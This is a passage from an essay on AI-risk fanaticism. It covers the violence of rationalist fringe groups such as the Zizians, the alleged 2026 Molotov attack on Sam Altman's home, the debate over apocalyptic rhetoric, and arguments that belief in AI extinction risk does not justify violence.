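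In politics, longtermists may have little to gain from appealing to the far future. Shulman and Thornley believe that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one with a strong longtermist policy. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a disaster, which do little for people alive now. They think governments should spend only as much on these as citizens are willing to pay.

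Hubinger can explain his concern by counting only people alive today. If the risk is 10%, reducing it by a thousandth would save 800,000 of them on average. Leila, the actuary who puts the risk at one in fifty million, would have to count future generations to explain hers, because eliminating that risk entirely would save an average of 160 people alive today, and the malaria charity could save as many for $800,000.

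## What the disposition has led people to do

Acting on her calculation costs Leila only her savings. Critics who use the word "fanatic" fear that others who follow such arguments will hurt someone. In a few cases, people in or near the movement have done serious harm or are accused of it.

### Three groups that went wrong

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), a study in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They probably spoke more frankly than they would have to a stranger, but Brennan's ties to the community could also have affected how much Brennan blamed it. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them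 harmless, and focuses on three that did harm.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took part of its philosophy from a role-playing game. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One member thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took a long time to trust people again. Dill also convinced some followers that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, so curing him was worth any amount of their time and money.

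Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. In one of its techniques, a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what he "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly annoyed with his partner might announce that he didn't love her, and then leave her. The researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many of them eventually decided that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious, and rival factions fought one another with rituals.

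The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around a blogger called Ziz LaSota, are connected with six violent deaths, which Leslie (2025) summarises in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*. During a dispute over rent, a member stabbed the group's elderly landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot two members, killing one. Lind survived, but in January 2025 someone stabbed him to death, allegedly to stop him testifying. A Border Patrol agent and another Zizian died in a gunfight in Vermont. The parents of another member died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania.

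Brennan believes the Zizians were violent because they held an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. The idea makes some sense because nobody gains by threatening a person who will certainly fight back, but it deters only people who know about it. A landlord has no reason to expect a tenant to fight to the death over rent, so he will still demand it, and a tenant who follows the theory must then fight.

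Brennan calls everything the study says about the Zizians "inherently speculative", because the group has no former members and its members cut themselves off from old friends. But in the next paragraph, Brennan calls the evidence for the decision theory explanation "unequivocal". The first description seems safer, though one detail supports the decision theory explanation. Maximilian Snyder, the man accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, so nobody had much chance to wear him down with isolation or lack of sleep.

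In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams (2026) instead writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Brennan's account of the motive fits the victims better, since a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents were not building AI.

### How belief turned into harm

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs caused the harm. Scholars of abusive groups, by contrast, often treat a group's beliefs as excuses for control that depends on threats and isolation.

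The process starts with the expectations set by Yudkowsky's essays, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and join a small elite that shapes the future. This appeals to people with severe problems, and many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or cut off from their families. Newcomers then find a community of ordinary people who have no special method of thinking. Many also believe that AI will soon kill everyone but lack the skills to help prevent it, so they join any project that might help or spend their days trying to repair their own minds.

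Taking ideas seriously and "agency" are rationalist virtues that become dangerous together. Agency means pursuing a goal even if that requires unusual actions or breaking rules. Brennan points out that people know what happens when someone behaves normally because enormous numbers have tried it, whereas nobody has tested a life that follows from a new theory of the mind. Consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong, also gives people a way to excuse the harm they cause, and one interviewee said that "something, something dead babies" justifies an awful lot.

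Followers then become isolated from people who would object. When a follower complained about him, Dill consulted several others and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the complainer. At Leverage, the isolation came about more by accident. Researchers lived together to save money, dated one another and relied on the organisation for therapy and meals. The research teams also kept their work secret, even from each other.

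Brennan's best evidence is Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which turned out well. It recruited talented young people to the same cause. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and out of work. When he lay in bed feeling tired, he would tell himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He did learn, and now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. Another resident remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job.

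Vulnerable people with a grandiose mission don't inevitably come to harm. Brennan thinks the difference lies in what people did all day. People at Benton House had tasks they could visibly fail at, while a member of one troubled group remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. Similarly, the Leverage team developing a cryptocurrency stayed more normal than the teams that spent their time examining one another's minds.

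This comparison is useful because the Leverage teams shared an employer and a theory. But the causation could run the other way, since people in distress may prefer to talk about it. Leverage also disliked firing anyone and moved struggling people from team to team, so some teams may have started with more troubled members.

The study can't show how common such groups are, because Brennan chose groups that had gone wrong and didn't compare them with churches, start-ups or theatre companies. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional".

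In most of these stories, people acted on beliefs about psychology or decision theory, and AI was the reason so much seemed to be at stake. An interviewee who knew about the Zizians said they had a story in which they mattered, and that it made small and big things seem equally big, so that a gunfight with the police felt like an argument about the dishes. Salamon told the New York Times that LaSota's circle had hoped to become main characters, found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway. This resembles the fragile identity that philosophers attribute to fanatics.

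Brennan doesn't want rationalists to stop exercising agency or taking ideas seriously, and credits both habits with early warnings about the pandemic and AI. The study's advice is to keep friends outside the group, to distrust long abstract arguments that end in permission to hurt someone, and to talk about ethical injunctions, such as the one against murder.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

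The clearest case of someone allegedly trying to kill because of AI came in April 2026. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) sets out the allegations in a federal *Criminal Complaint*. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document.

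In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he said he had killed or tried to kill Altman and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived.

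Moreno-Gama had expressed such views before. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes messages in which he called AI development "a race to the grave". CNN's Clare Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

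Some commentators called him an activist for PauseAI, the movement to halt the most advanced AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no role in the organisation and attended no events. He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it told him yes and that he stopped posting.

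Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. California has charged him with two counts of it and with attempted arson, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. They carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

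His public defender says he was in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis would make him eligible for a treatment programme in place of prosecution, though his lawyers weren't then asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The FBI describes the attack as planned and targeted. The two descriptions may both be accurate, since a person with psychosis can still make plans, but if he was ill, his case is weaker evidence of how the belief affects people who are well.

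### Whether apocalyptic language is to blame

Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support or commit extreme acts. The examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten a collapse, and Theodore Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly twenty years to bring down industrial society. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Sharon Goldman, in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Brennan's interviewees described similar recruits.

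Abrams's examples all come from people who turned violent, so they can't show how often expecting doom leads to violence. A poll that Abrams cites suggests that it very rarely does. In 2022 nearly 40% of American adults, around 100 million people, believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attacked anyone. People can also turn violent over AI without expecting it to end the world. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired into the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers".

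But a very rare effect can still matter when the audience is large. If a warning reaches 50 million people and makes one in ten million of them violent, it produces five attackers.

PauseAI answers that it condemns all violence and that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public server. It also argues that frightened people look for something to do and, without a peaceful movement, would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Moreno-Gama's history is poor evidence for either side, because nobody is known to have encouraged him on the two forums and the moderators who warned him didn't change his mind.

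The case of Sam Kirchner is harder for the movement, because he was not an outsider but a co-founder of Stop AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she had earlier expelled him and his co-founder from her group because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. In November 2025 he allegedly assaulted a Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI behaved responsibly. Its public statement, which appears in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, shows that it had alerted the AI companies' security teams.

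Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to speak from "facts and not fear". This standard is hard to apply when people disagree about the facts. Soares, for example, thinks it is sober to say that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The standard would also restrain the AI companies, since most of Abrams's examples of alarming language come from executives, including Altman. After the attack, Altman acknowledged the "sincere concern" behind much criticism of AI and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Local News Matters reported.

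It seems wrong to ask people who believe a danger is extreme to hide that belief, but it's reasonable to ask them not to exaggerate their certainty and to make clear which responses they reject. Speakers who do both aren't guilty of a crime that a listener commits, though they still have reason to care who is listening.

### The airstrike sentence

Much of this argument concerns one sentence in Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which Time magazine published in March 2023. He called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train AI. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium.

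The investor Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrike" as proof that the movement was violent. In April 2026 Shapira, a PauseAI member, debated the article with Steven Balik, a short seller who calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Shapira argued that Yudkowsky was only describing how states would enforce a treaty, and that a treaty without enforcement is worthless.

That defence is slightly too generous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that the sentence concerns countries outside the agreement, which never promised to obey it. Bombing them goes beyond enforcing a treaty among its members and could start a war. Someone can reasonably find the proposal appalling, but it is about what governments should do openly and doesn't give private individuals permission to attack anybody. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent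 Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that all government rests on force but still distinguishes lawful force from individual violence.

### "If you believed it, you would be violent"

Some critics argue that peaceful believers can't be sincere:

1. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone must think that almost any act that would prevent it is justified.
2. Violence against AI developers would help to prevent it.
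3. So a sincere believer would be violent.

Hardly any believers in AI risk are violent. Some people conclude from this that the believers are pretending, and others that the belief is dangerous because believers will one day see that it implies violence. Both views assume that sincere belief requires violence, and Moreno-Gama's line about leading by example suggests that he thought so too.

The second premise is the weakest, even for a strict consequentialist. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and a company that loses an executive appoints another. Knut Haukelid could hope to achieve something by sinking a ferry because it carried a scarce material that Germany couldn't easily replace. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues, according to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, that stopping any one company, researcher or national data centre would leave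 the overall course unchanged. He thinks only an international treaty could change it.

Violence also puts such a treaty at risk. Suppose that a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a treaty, and that the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. If an attack makes the campaigners look like terrorists and cuts their chance of success from 5% to 4.9%, it raises the expected risk by

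0.001 × 0.2 = 1 in 5,000.

To offset the risk it adds, the attack would have to lower the risk by as much in some other way, and frightening one executive is very unlikely to do that. Having eight billion lives at stake doesn't change this, because that number multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

The first premise also fails for people who accept moral limits on how to pursue a good end. They won't kill even when killing seems likely to do more good than harm. They can firmly believe in the danger and be sincerely peaceful, just as someone can want a cure for cancer without being willing to kidnap people for experiments.

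The reply from consequences, however, depends on disputed facts. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that successful violent organisations frighten people into not calling them violent, and that academics are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Another asked whether Hamas's violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and he thought the movement was gaining leverage even as people criticised its fringe.

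The calculation also changes for someone who thinks a treaty has no chance, because an attack can't reduce that chance and the main downside in the example disappears. A believer who has lost hope is therefore more dangerous than a hopeful one with the same p(doom). If 100,000 members of a movement each weigh the question and 99.99% decide against violence, ten decide in favour. A rule against killing would hold those ten back only if they accepted it.

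### What most believers do

Most people who share the belief act on it in ordinary ways, such as testing models, writing papers, drafting laws and giving money. The Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, condemned the attack on the day it happened, in the *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Elmore was travelling to Washington that week to demonstrate on Capitol Hill and meet members of Congress. Hinton and Coxon left their jobs and spoke to the press.

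A few go further without hurting anyone. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and later went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. This conduct is zealous, and Elmore rejects the illegal forms of it, but activists have used the same methods for many causes that few people now call fanatical.

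No one seems to have established how often people who fear extinction from AI become violent, or whether they do so more often than other people of the same age and state of health. That would require knowing how many people hold the belief, and surveys about "risk" don't separate people who are terrified from those who are mildly concerned. The number of relevant violent acts is also uncertain, because it depends on what the courts decide about Moreno-Gama and on whether the Zizians' victims died because of beliefs about AI or a dispute over rent.
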